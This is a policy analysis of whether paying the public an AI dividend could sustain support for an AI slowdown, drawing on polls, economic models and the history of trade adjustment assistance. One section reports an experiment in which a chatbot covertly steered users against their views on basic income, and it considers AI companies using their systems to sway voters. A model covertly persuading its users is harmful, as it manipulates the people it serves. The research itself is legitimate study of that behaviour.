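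### How much AI weighs in a vote

Few voters rank AI among their top issues, even among those who think it could end humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI in their top two, so only about one in 14 of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly.

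Surveys have continued to find that AI is a low priority for voters, including one for a group with reason to want a different result. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, who supports AI regulation. Half thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters cared about. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 84% of likely voters named threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or health care as their top issue.

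Voters may come to care more about AI. It climbed faster than any other issue in Blue Rose's ranking, and 74% of voters told the AI Policy Institute they expected it to become a more important political issue. For now, politicians can safely avoid the subject. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes Democrats with presidential ambitions declining to back a pause that most of their voters support.

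A slowdown is easier to start than to defend when few voters see it as a priority. In a hypothetical electorate of 100 people, 65 favor the slowdown and 35 oppose it. One in 20 supporters would choose a candidate based on the issue, but one in five opponents would, because they own technology shares or work in the industry. A candidate who defends the slowdown gains about 3 votes and loses 7, even though most voters support it.

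A dividend could change this result without persuading any opponents. If regular payments led one in eight supporters to vote on the issue, the candidate would gain 8 votes and lose 7. A dividend may therefore be most useful for making existing supporters care more, which a poll of support for a pause would not detect.

### How far arguments move people

Opinions on unfamiliar issues are often easy to change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* on the issue of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone that closely resembles an AI dividend. They chose the issue partly because few Americans have firm views on it.

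Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they split the voters into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of basic income whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end of the study with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

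Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of quiet persuasion by a chatbot moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. One open conversation moved it by 21 points. The quiet chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never encountered the subject. Users rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

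These findings partly answer Barnett's concern that AI companies could use their own systems to turn voters against restraint. A company that tried this secretly would probably gain little and annoy its customers. An open campaign could do much more if people listened. A 21-point drop would cut the 67% support for a pause in Verasight's poll to 46%, but that would require almost every voter to sit through a one-sided conversation that nobody rebutted.

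The open conversation moved people who had supported basic income nearly twice as far (0.42 standard deviations) as people who had opposed it (0.22). If the same were true of a dividend, critics could talk supporters out of it more easily than advocates could win opponents over. The comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The study measured basic income opinions immediately after the open conversation, so it doesn't show how long the 21-point shift lasted. Some of it may have faded. In a side test, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present a favorable view of social media, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. Public consent would have to last through years of arguments from both sides, and no experiment has followed people for that long.

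### Sharing the wealth

Tilo reports that 81% of respondents to the Verasight poll about the stock transfer backed giving the federal government the power to block the release of AI systems it deemed risky. At least half of the respondents must have supported both that power and the transfer, so many people see no conflict between owning AI companies and restricting them.

But the survey didn't ask whether respondents would still want the restriction if it meant a smaller payment from the fund. The question also described taking shares from unpopular companies, with no visible loss to most respondents. The survey is better evidence that people want AI companies to give something up than that a check would change their votes.

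### Data centers, where people already act

Data centers are the one issue on which Americans have turned worries about AI into votes and local laws. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building an AI data center in their community and 24% supported it. An Annenberg poll from around the same time offered a neutral option and found 49% opposed, 21% in favor and 30% neutral. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in both polls, but the neutral option shows that some of the opposition is weak.

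An article in City Journal, a conservative magazine, favors wider use of AI but estimates that about 7 in 10 Americans now oppose an AI data center in their area, more than would oppose a nuclear plant. The article notes that New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for large data centers in June 2026. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Dozens of local governments have adopted their own. In the November ballot measures, voters rejected data centers almost everywhere, in line with the opposition they had already expressed in polls.

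Their reasons were mostly local. Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Someone's opposition to a building that might raise their electricity bill is weak evidence that the same person would vote to hold back an AI model, because a capability slowdown has no building site and its benefits are harder to notice.

Opposition to local data centers also seems negotiable. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would ban a local data center if the alternative was allowing it with no AI-specific rules. Only 38% would ban it if the alternative included safety requirements and worker protections, and 47% would then allow it. Among Quinnipiac respondents who supported a local data center, 77% gave job creation as a reason. A company that offered jobs and lower electricity bills might therefore win consent for construction. Payments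 can end a restraint as well as protect it, and companies could offer them one town at a time.

### Other countries

American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. City Journal cites an Ipsos survey of 32 countries in which Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their economy worse. Ipsos also found that people in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Voters who expect AI to make their country richer would put G higher than worried Americans do, so an international slowdown might need larger payments in the most hopeful countries.

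South Koreans are already arguing about how to share the gains from AI. In May 2026, government officials intervened to prevent a planned 18-day strike by union members at Samsung Electronics. Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon then said that the benefits of AI must also go to the public and predicted more such disputes as AI companies grew. Those making these demands assume that the industry will keep growing. If a government met the demands by sharing AI profits, its voters might become less willing to slow the industry.

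### The missing experiment

None of these polls or experiments tested support for a pause that came with a dividend. Verasight asked about a pause in one survey and a public fund in another, and Velez and colleagues measured opinions about cash payments without mentioning limits on AI. An experiment could test the combination by describing the same slowdown to everyone and randomly varying the payment.

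The description would have to include the slowdown's real drawbacks. Respondents could read that a law would hold back more capable AI for five years while existing AI stayed available. They could also read that some medical advances would come later, that technology shares might fall and that China might catch up. Every group would read this same description, and the groups would differ only in what they read next.

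| Group | Additional information | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | None | How much support exists without money |
| Tied dividend | $250, $1,000 or $4,000 a year, ending if the slowdown ends | Whether payment adds support or drives it away |
| Untied dividend | $1,000 a year with or without the slowdown | Whether people credit the slowdown for money they would get anyway |
| Share fund | $1,000 a year at full speed, $600 during the slowdown | Whether a stake in AI companies weakens support |
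| Risk evidence | No payment, but a short account of the dangers | Whether information does more than money |

Each person would say whether they would keep the slowdown for another year, talk to a chatbot that argued for ending it, and then answer again. They would also choose between two invented candidates who differed on the slowdown, taxes, health care and party, so researchers could see whether a dividend made the slowdown matter more to their vote. Researchers could also invite participants to sign a real petition or donate part of their fee to a campaign on either side. Three months later, the researchers would ask again and check whether people remembered what the payment depended on.

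The different amounts would help estimate the price of consent. Suppose 60% of people would keep the slowdown with no payment, 64% with $250 and 70% with $1,000. Because everyone receives the dividend, the $1,000 payment would cost $10,000 a year for each additional supporter, compared with $6,250 for the $250 payment. Lower support in the $250 group than in the unpaid group would suggest that the payment had crowded out other motives, as in the Swiss nuclear waste survey.

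If the tied dividend preserved more support than no payment did after the chatbot's arguments, that would strengthen the case that sharing gains can sustain a slowdown. Lower support in the share-fund group than in the unpaid group would confirm that the wrong kind of dividend builds support for faster AI development. If the unpaid group's support held up after both the arguments and the choice of candidates, the government would have little reason to pay voters.

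Researchers would need nearly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two. The study would have seven groups, counting the three sizes of tied dividend separately, so it would need a little over 10,000 people, about three times as many as Velez and colleagues recruited.

Any payment described in a poll would be imaginary, and people who have never received a check may misjudge how they would feel about losing it. A field experiment could test this with real money, using one of the local data center moratoria. A foundation would pay some randomly chosen residents $50 a month for as long as the moratorium stood, pay others the same amount unconditionally, and pay a third group nothing. When the moratorium came up for renewal, the researchers could compare how many people in each group voted and how many spoke at the public hearing. They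 would need legal advice first, because a payment that depends on the result of a vote could count as buying votes.

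## How much money a slowdown would leave to share

In the first years of a slowdown, an AI dividend would probably come to a few hundred dollars per person, and even $1,000 would take good luck with share prices. The amount depends on how much the slowdown stops. If governments hold back only frontier development, they can draw on the sales and share prices of companies that still sell existing models. If they also cap the growth of computing, they can sell permits. If nearly everything stops, most of this income will eventually end. None of the three cases could fund Plan A's $45,000, because in that scenario the money comes from AI far better than today's.

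### What a pause would do to share prices

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, modeled how a pause would affect the stock market, partly out of concern for personal investments and to predict how hard people would fight a pause. In the model, an international agency enforces strict limits for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, capabilities advance a fifth as fast, and cheaper computing power attracts more customers to existing AI systems. Training then resumes under rules that hold progress to half its old rate.

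The S&P 500 falls 27.8% immediately and is still down 17.6% a year later. AI companies lose much more than the rest.

| Companies | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | −69% | −64% |
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | −56% | −50% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −44% | −34% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | −34% | −24% |
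| Other S&P 500 companies | $35 trillion | −12% | −1% |

In McCluskey's analysis, the length of a pause makes little difference to stock prices. A one-year pause lowers the S&P 500 by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%. If that is right, investors would object far more to starting a slowdown than to extending one. But the investors in this analysis always expect training to resume, and a slowdown with no end date could lower prices more.

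The share of AI's value that depends on new training matters more. The S&P 500 falls 22.2% if most of the value comes from existing models and 31.2% if most of it needs new ones. So the drop would be large even if businesses have years of gains left in current models.

These are one investor's structured guesses. The model's output also lists an implied loss of about $840 trillion for the AI sector, which cannot be right for companies valued at $37 trillion in the same model. The percentages therefore need a wide margin of error.

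A household with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would be down $17,600 after a year. An annual dividend of $1,000 would take more than 17 years to recover that loss. Households without shares would avoid it. Borrowers might benefit, because McCluskey expects interest rates of roughly 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one.

### If only frontier training stops

In June 2026, Bernie Sanders's Senate office valued the proposed fund of AI shares at $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. If a slowdown halved the value of the shares, the payment would be about $515. In McCluskey's model, the four groups of AI companies together lose 43% of their value at first, which would reduce the payment to about $590. A fund that held only shares in frontier developers would lose more.

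The office promises that the companies, not the government, will bear the losses if the companies lose value. That is true for the Treasury, which would have paid nothing for the shares. But people who expected $1,030 would still get less.

Finding the cash would be harder than the 5% figure suggests. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the dividends companies pay their shareholders, according to Roll Call. The public would own half the shares, so companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the public to receive $350 billion. McCluskey estimates that all AI revenue would be $911 billion in the first year of a pause. If costs took 60% of that, profits would be about $364 billion. If companies paid out all of those profits and reinvested nothing, the public's half would be about $540 a person. To pay more than that, the fund would have to sell shares or borrow.

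A tax on the use of AI would raise much less at the rates now under discussion. For every $100 billion of revenue, a 3% tax raises $3 billion, or about $9 a person. The table applies that rate to McCluskey's revenue forecasts.

| Year | AI revenue with a pause | Payment per person | AI revenue without a pause | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $0.91 trillion | $80 | $1.52 trillion | $134 |
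| 2030 | $1.67 trillion | $147 | $3.84 trillion | $339 |
| 2035 | $7.39 trillion | $652 | $32.42 trillion | $2,861 |

These payment estimates are probably too high, because McCluskey's revenue figure covers far more than sales of AI models. Revenue falls only 2% in the first year of the pause and grows by a third in the next, which supports the claim that existing AI could keep a dividend growing. But paying everyone $1,000 in 2028 would require a tax of about 37%.

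### If governments also cap computing

Plan A contains the only detailed estimate of what permits could raise. The scenario allows the United States 80 million robots in 2032, with a permit for each costing about $200,000. The permits are worth $16 trillion in total, or about $46,000 for each of 350 million people, which is close to the scenario's per-person figure of $45,000.

The match is partly luck. According to passages from Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the scenario pays the dividend only to adults and funds it with most of the fees on both robots and computing power. Paying $45,000 to about 270 million adults would take roughly $12 trillion, or three-quarters of the robot money alone. The total also depends on whether companies pay once or every year. If the country had 20 million robots in 2031 and companies bought permits only for the 60 million they added,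 robot permit sales would come to $12 trillion.

Later payments are harder to estimate. Benzinga's figures rise from $45,000 in 2032 to $1 million in 2035, or 2.8-fold a year. The caps on robots and computing power rise fourfold a year, so the fee per unit would have to fall by about 30% a year. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, an eightfold annual rise that would require the fee to double each year. Alexander says the scenario ties the dividend to computing power and adjusts the dollar amounts for extreme deflation, so these amounts are a poor guide to what a check would buy today.

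Both versions depend on extraordinary growth. Paying out $12 trillion would take about 42% of US GDP in 2024. If the economy grew 3% a year until 2031 and then 50% in 2032, as in the scenario, the dividend would take about 22% of GDP in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report growth of around 85% by 2032–33. A reader comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year.

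Many economists doubt that growth like this is possible. In a survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain even double-digit growth, which has no precedent. AI policy researcher Séb Krier, whose critique appears in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, rejects the scenario's assumptions that AI will spread extremely fast and that explosive growth is near.

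The revenue depends on the growth forecast because the forecast affects how much companies will pay for permits. If a permit lasts five years, a company will pay $200,000 only if it expects the robot to earn at least $40,000 a year beyond its other costs. If the robot earned $5,000 a year beyond those costs, the permit would be worth $25,000, and selling 80 million permits would raise $2 trillion, or about $5,700 a person. If companies wanted fewer than 80 million robots, the cap would not limit them and a permit would be worth nothing. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024.

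If a slowdown held AI near its present level, permits for computing power would be worth more than permits for robots, because companies already want more chips than they can get. For every 10% of AI revenue that the government collected through permits, it would be able to pay each person about $270, based on McCluskey's 2028 figures. Customers would bear part of the cost, because a cap would make computing scarcer and raise the price of AI services. Heavy users could lose more to higher prices than they received from the dividend.

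### If nearly everything stops

Under Plan S, the AI Futures Project's near-total halt, existing models keep running. If AI revenue then stayed at $911 billion a year, a 3% usage tax would pay about $80 a person each year. That equals the first-year payment under a milder pause, but it would not grow.

A share fund would do better at first. Investors might pay 15 times yearly profit for companies that could no longer grow much. At that price, and with costs at 60% of revenue, the AI companies would be worth about $5.5 trillion, and a 5% payout on the public's half would come to about $400 a person. The payment could be higher for a while because the companies would no longer have to pay for training. But chips wear out, so if the halt also stopped the production of new ones, the business that funded the dividend would shrink every year.

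If governments had to switch the chips off, there would be no AI revenue, and the money for a dividend would have to come from other taxes or borrowing. Paying everyone in the United States $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion annually, about 1.2% of American output in 2024. Borrowing that amount every year for eight years would add more than 9% of output to the federal debt, before interest.

### Why most gains never become taxable profit

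Much of what people gain from AI never appears in a company's accounts. Suppose a customer values an AI service at $50 a month, pays $20 for it, and costs the company $8 to serve. The customer gains $30 and the company $12. If competition and cheaper computing then bring the price down to $5 and the cost to $2, the customer's gain rises to $45 and the company's falls to $3. A 21% tax on profits would collect 63 cents instead of $2.52, so the government would have less to share even though the total gain had risen from $42 to $48.

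The government also taxes AI profits lightly. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) use Congressional Budget Office estimates of around 6% for the tax rate on ordinary returns from new equipment. After allowing for more heavily taxed profits and for evasion, they assume the government would collect about 15% of the extra income that AI brings to wealthy owners of capital.

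Falling prices could keep spreading gains during a slowdown even if no model became more capable. If the price of a task fell by three-quarters each year, a business that paid $1,000 for it today would pay $250 after one year and about $63 after two. Most of the savings on that task would come in the first year. Later gains would have to come from new uses, such as a small clinic or a school district buying help it could not afford before.

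The rules of the slowdown would determine how long prices for AI services kept falling. New, more efficient models are one source of lower prices, so a ban on all training and algorithm research would slow the decline. Allowing that research would keep prices falling, but would also make it easier to train dangerous models in secret.

### When the gains become large enough to share

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates how productive AI must become before a government can fund a large transfer from its gains. Its model holds fixed which tasks machines can do and which need people, so AI only makes the automated tasks more productive, by a factor γ, where γ = 1 represents automation before AI. This assumption suits a slowdown fairly well, since existing AI models could become more useful within the tasks they already do.

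Because people still have to do the other tasks, they limit how much the economy gains when machines improve. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another. If automated tasks earned a share R of national output before AI, they earn R · γ^(1/σ) afterwards. The government collects a share Θ of what is left after costs, so it can fund a transfer worth a share b of output when

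Θ · (1 − c) · R · γ^(1/σ) ≥ b

Solving for γ gives the threshold:

γ* = [b / (Θ · (1 − c) · R)]^σ

| Symbol | Meaning | Nayebi's central value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Transfer as a share of output | 11%, or $12,000 a year per adult |
| Θ | Share of AI income that the public captures | 14.5%, the effective federal corporate tax rate |
| c | Share that goes to operating and compliance costs | 60% |
| σ | Ease of substituting one task for another | 0.66 |
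| R | Share of output from automated tasks before AI | About 14%, implied by the other values |

Nayebi derives R from the share of tasks that machines can do (42%) and the amount of capital in the economy (about 3.3 years of output). With these values, AI would have to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive. If the public captured a third of the income instead of 14.5%, the threshold would fall to 3.2. Changing tax and ownership rules could therefore do as much for the dividend as making AI 75% more productive, and Congress could do this while frontier development was paused. Raising the public's share beyond a third helps less and less, so full nationalization would add little.

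The government could not fund the largest transfer, which needs 11% of output, by capturing 14.5% of the 40% of AI income left after costs. That would give it 5.8% of AI income. Even if AI earned every dollar in the economy, this would be only 5.8% of output, about half of what the transfer needs. The next table applies the same calculation to smaller payments by scaling Nayebi's thresholds.

| Yearly payment per adult | Share of output | γ needed if the public captures 14.5% | Share of output automated tasks must earn | γ needed if the public captures 33% | Share of output automated tasks must earn |
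|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 11% | 5.6 | 190% (impossible) | 3.2 | 83% |
| $5,450 | 5% | 3.3 | 86% | 1.9 | 38% |
| $1,090 | 1% | 1.2 | 17% | Below 1 | 8% |

A payment of around $1,000 therefore looks affordable, while anything close to a basic income does not. But some of the money in the bottom row is not new, because the formula includes income from tasks that machines did before AI, and the government already taxes that income and spends the proceeds. At γ = 1, the formula gives a transfer of about $880 per adult, all of which would come out of the existing budget. If AI doubled the productivity of automated tasks, the additional money would be about $1,640 per adult.

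A slowdown would affect costs as well as γ. Nayebi's cost share includes training, so a company that trained less would have more income to share. Cutting the cost share from 60% to 50% lowers the threshold for the $12,000 transfer from 5.6 to 4.8, though stricter monitoring and safety rules could use up the savings. A slowdown that kept new companies out of the market would also increase the leaders' profits. Nayebi finds that this makes a transfer easier to fund, but warns that concentrated markets harm customers in other ways.

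### What faster growth would do for the budget

Dynan and colleagues ask how AI would affect the whole federal budget. They build four scenarios on Congressional Budget Office projections for the next 30 years and do not assign odds to any scenario.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Reduction in workers | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 10 years | Debt after 30 years, compared with the baseline |
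|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | +5% | −39% of GDP |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | +5% | −49% of GDP |
| Job losses, with new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | +5% | −49% of GDP |
| Permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +9% | −49% of GDP |

The last scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the others, but it improves the budget no more than the two before it, because all the new income goes to owners of capital. The government taxes them at 15% instead of the 25.9% that the richest fifth of households pay on average. If the extra income went to both workers and owners in the richest fifth, the debt would fall by 94% of GDP.

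These improvements do not leave a surplus. Without them, the debt would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 30 years, and even with them it ends up higher than it is now in every scenario in the table. Most of the improvement, including 30 of the 39 points in the first scenario, also depends on letting pensions and public services fall behind incomes. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would allow this, because lawmakers have generally kept taxes and most spending stable as shares of GDP. A dividend would therefore have to come from the same money as retirees' benefits.

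These sums also could not support a full basic income. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. Multiplying the extra GDP after ten years by the tax rate gives a rough estimate of a smaller dividend. In the scenario with permanent job losses, a 15% tax rate on an additional 9% of GDP would raise 1.35% of GDP, or about $1,470 per adult in an economy the size of 2024's. If the gains built up evenly, the payment in the third year would be about $440. None of the scenarios includes a slowdown, which would reduce both figures.

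The distribution of income also affects G, the gain voters think they forgo. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one that uses autonomous agents. The economy with agents grows faster by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year, assuming developers solve the safety problems. If a slowdown reduced growth by that much from its first year, output in the third year would be about 8% lower than without the slowdown. That is roughly $8,700 per adult, far more than any dividend from existing AI.

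But the average doesn't show how the money would have been distributed. In three of the four scenarios in the table, the bottom 80% of households receive none of the extra income. A slowdown would cost them little in wages or profits, and it might protect their jobs in the two scenarios with job losses. If they understood that, their G would be far below $8,700, and a few hundred dollars could matter. The same amount would not matter to them if they believed a company that told them they were all missing out on a boom.

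### The payment comes late

The losses from a slowdown would begin before there was much money to share. Share prices would fall as soon as investors expected a slowdown, and jobs could keep disappearing as businesses adopted existing AI. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario with new jobs, 3 million people are out of work or out of the labor force because of AI at any given time. Both effects reach their full extent within the first decade, while the budget improves gradually over 30 years.

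A public wealth fund makes people wait longer for money because it pays out only its investment returns. Suppose a tax on AI raises $50 billion a year. If the government sends that money straight to the public, everyone gets about $147 a year. If it puts the money into a fund that pays out 5% of its value each year, everyone gets about $7 after the first year and $74 after the tenth. The fund's payment would match the direct one only after 20 years, but it would continue even if the tax ended.

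The government could avoid the wait by borrowing to buy shares, but Dynan and colleagues call that a leveraged bet on business returns. If it borrowed $7 trillion at 4% and the fund paid out 5%, the difference would be $70 billion a year, or about $206 a person. A slowdown that cut the value of the shares by 28% would leave the public owing almost $2 trillion more than the shares were worth. The fund would also miss any gains that investors had already built into the price. Senator Sanders's bill avoids these problems by taking the shares as a tax.

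Borrowing to pay the dividend itself would be simpler. If the first AI money arrived three years after the slowdown began, paying everyone $1,000 a year until then would cost about $1 trillion. At McCluskey's interest rate of 7%, the interest would be about $71 billion a year. That would cut each later payment by $210, so a $590 dividend would fall to $380 just as voters were deciding whether the slowdown had been worth it.

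Nayebi advises establishing public claims on AI income early, before companies' contracts and tax arrangements make that income hard to reach. Dynan and colleagues add that a later Congress would find an ownership stake harder to undo than a tax rate. But payments that start before a slowdown and would continue after it give voters no reason to support the slowdown.

The government could collect the money early and hold it until the slowdown started. At McCluskey's revenue estimates for 2026 and 2027, a 3% tax would raise $45 billion by the start of 2028, enough to pay each American about $130 once.

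## Whether compensating workers bought support for free trade

Payments during a slowdown would start small and arrive late, so it matters how much support governments have won with payments in the past. Trade policy has the longest record. A country that lowers its tariffs usually gets richer overall, but some of its factories close, and politicians have long promised to help the people who lose their jobs. The United States did this through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program begun in 1962 that paid for retraining and topped up unemployment benefits.

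In 1939, the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and use the money to make up other people's losses, leaving nobody worse off. Economists often treat a policy as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do, but voters are more likely to care whether the compensation is paid.

### Embedded liberalism

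Ruggie (1982), in *International Regimes, Transactions, and Change*, named the political version of this idea "embedded liberalism." Before the First World War, governments on the gold standard kept trade open even when their citizens lost jobs as a result. In the 1930s, they tried to protect jobs by closing their borders to trade. In Ruggie's account, the governments that rebuilt the world economy after 1945 wanted both open trade and secure citizens. They lowered trade barriers through agreements among many countries, and used public spending and social insurance to soften the effects at home. Citizens put up with the disruption because they expected the state to protect them from the worst of it.

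If governments struck this bargain, countries that trade more should also spend more. Rodrik (1998), in *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, found that they do, among both rich and poor countries and for most kinds of government spending. Rodrik thinks the spending works as insurance, because public jobs and services give people some security when world prices turn against their country's exports. In a working paper of the same title, Rodrik tested this by adding measures of risk, such as how unpredictable a country's export and import prices were and how few products it exported. Openness was associated with larger governments in countries that faced these risks, but it no longer predicted government size on its own once the analysis included them.

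Alesina and Wacziarg (1997), in *Openness, Country Size and the Government*, argue that open countries spend more because they tend to be small, rather than because of openness itself or fear of risk. Small countries have fewer people to share the fixed costs of a government, so they spend more per person, and they also trade more because their home markets are small. Other economists suspect that open countries spend more because foreigners bear some of the cost. When a government takes workers away from export industries, exports become scarcer and foreign customers pay more for them.

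Even if Rodrik is right, a large government in an open economy doesn't prove that the spending changed anyone's mind about trade. Hays, Ehrlich and Peinhardt (2005), in *Government Spending and Public Support for Trade in the OECD*, looked for that effect in surveys of individuals in rich democracies. They found that programs protecting people from import losses were associated with less opposition to free trade, which supports the bargain.

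National averages show a less consistent link between social spending and support for free trade. In a table from the Real Instituto Elcano, a Spanish think tank, the average score for support for free trade across 22 countries in 2003 was 2.58. Sweden, which spent 30% of its output on social programs, scored 3.12, and the United States, which spent 15%, scored 2.35. But South Korea spent only 5% and scored 2.60, while Poland spent 22% and scored 2.23. Countries with generous welfare states also differ from others in many other ways, including how much their citizens trust the government, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the effect of spending from the effect of trust.

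### Why voters reject a reform that would help most of them

Compensation has to appeal to people who don't yet know whether they will need it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows with a simple example how this uncertainty can defeat a policy that would benefit the majority.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 work in industries that a tariff protects and 40 work in industries that would grow without it. If the government removes the tariff, the 40 gain 0.2 units each. Twenty of the protected workers move into the growing industries and also gain 0.2 each, while the other 40 lose 0.2 each. The reform leaves 60 people better off and 40 worse off, for a net gain of 4 units. If all the workers knew in advance how the reform would affect them, it would pass by 60 votes to 40.

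In this example, the 60 protected workers cannot tell which 20 of them will move. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, for an average loss of 0.067. All 60 vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40. The workers are rational, don't mind taking risks, and know that most people would end up better off.

The natural remedy is to compensate the losers. Their losses total 8, so the government could cover them in full by taxing each of the 60 winners about 0.133.

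| Group | Workers | Gain or loss without compensation | Gain or loss with full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in growing industries | 40 | +0.2 | +0.067 |
| Move into growing industries | 20 | +0.2 | +0.067 |
| Stay in shrinking industries | 40 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Average protected worker, before the vote | 60 | −0.067 | +0.022 |

With compensation, a protected worker expects to gain a little and votes yes. But once the tariff is gone, the 60 winners are a majority, and each could keep another 0.133 by voting to cancel the tax. Fernandez and Rodrik note that this commitment problem limits a government's ability to buy votes for a reform with transfers. In the example, a protected worker should vote yes only if they think there is at least a 75% chance that the government will keep paying.

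Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that hurts most of them. Suppose 90 of 100 workers start in protected industries, and removing the tariff would give 30 people 0.3 each and cost the other 70 people 0.067 each. Before the vote, the average protected worker expects to gain 0.015, so the reform passes. Afterwards, the 70 losers know who they are and can repeal it. By contrast, a mistaken rejection can last forever, because voters never find out how they would have fared under the reform. Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's firmest defender.

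A 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, adds another reason an adopted reform might survive a second vote. People move into the work that the reform rewards and then vote to keep the reform, even if they would have opposed it had they known the outcome from the start.

In this argument, a capability slowdown is at first the reform, and voters who are unsure what they would lose might refuse it. Once the law takes effect, returning to full speed becomes the reform. Most people would not know whether faster AI would bring them a better job or eliminate the one they had, so many would prefer to leave the law alone, and they would learn nothing that might change their minds while the slowdown lasted. AI companies could promise to share the gains from resuming, but voters would have the same reason to doubt that promise as the protected workers had.

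This bias toward the existing policy would cost nothing and could be worth more than a few hundred dollars a year. It would weaken if another country developed AI much faster, because voters could see the results there. It would not reassure people who already knew they had lost, such as shareholders on the day prices fell. Voters could approve a slowdown while its costs were uncertain, then reject it in a second vote once the costs were clear.

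### How Congress kept its promise

The 60-year history of Trade Adjustment Assistance shows what happens to a promise to compensate workers. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft 2026), a history by a former White House budget official, traces the idea to the head of the steelworkers' union, who proposed it in 1954 to a presidential commission, which rejected it 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy took it up as a senator, and it helped him win organized labor's endorsement in 1960. It became part of the 1962 law that allowed deep tariff cuts.

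Under that law, workers who proved that imports had cost them their jobs could get up to 75% of their old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if they were in training. In more than six years, workers and firms filed 26 applications, and the government rejected every one. Congress had tightened the wording during negotiations, and the commission that judged the claims read it even more strictly. The first approvals came in November 1969.

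Congress loosened the program's rules in 1974, when the president needed votes for new powers to negotiate trade deals, and officials approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. After claims soared in 1980, President Reagan persuaded Congress to cut the payments, and officials became stricter, so the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in each of the next two years. The program, which unions had long called "burial insurance," grew again in 2002, when a president wanted a trade bill, and in 2009, during a recession.

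Congress let the program lapse in 2022. The Labor Department stopped accepting petitions for anyone who lost a job after June 30 of that year, according to *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration* (Balcazar and Lee, 2025). The second Trump administration has proposed ending what remains of the program.

Trade agreements were always more secure than the assistance promised to workers in return. An agreement changed prices and investment at once, and undoing it took a deliberate political fight. The assistance needed new money and periodic renewal, so opponents could end it by doing nothing. The 1974 law created a trust fund that would have grown with imports and might have protected the money from later Congresses, but the government never put it into operation.

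A dividend would have one advantage over this arrangement. Displaced workers could not reverse a tariff cut after the help stopped, but voters who lost their dividend could withdraw their consent to a slowdown at the next election. A government that wanted the slowdown to last would therefore have a reason to keep paying. But one that opposed it could stop the dividend, wait for support to fall, and then end the slowdown with voters' backing.

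### What compensation did to votes

Studies of American elections give the most direct evidence on whether compensation increased support for free trade. In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) compared the number of workers in each place who had lost jobs to foreign competition over eight years with changes in the president's share of the vote. Voters punished the president much more for local jobs lost to foreign competition than for those lost for other reasons, especially when a company had moved the work abroad.

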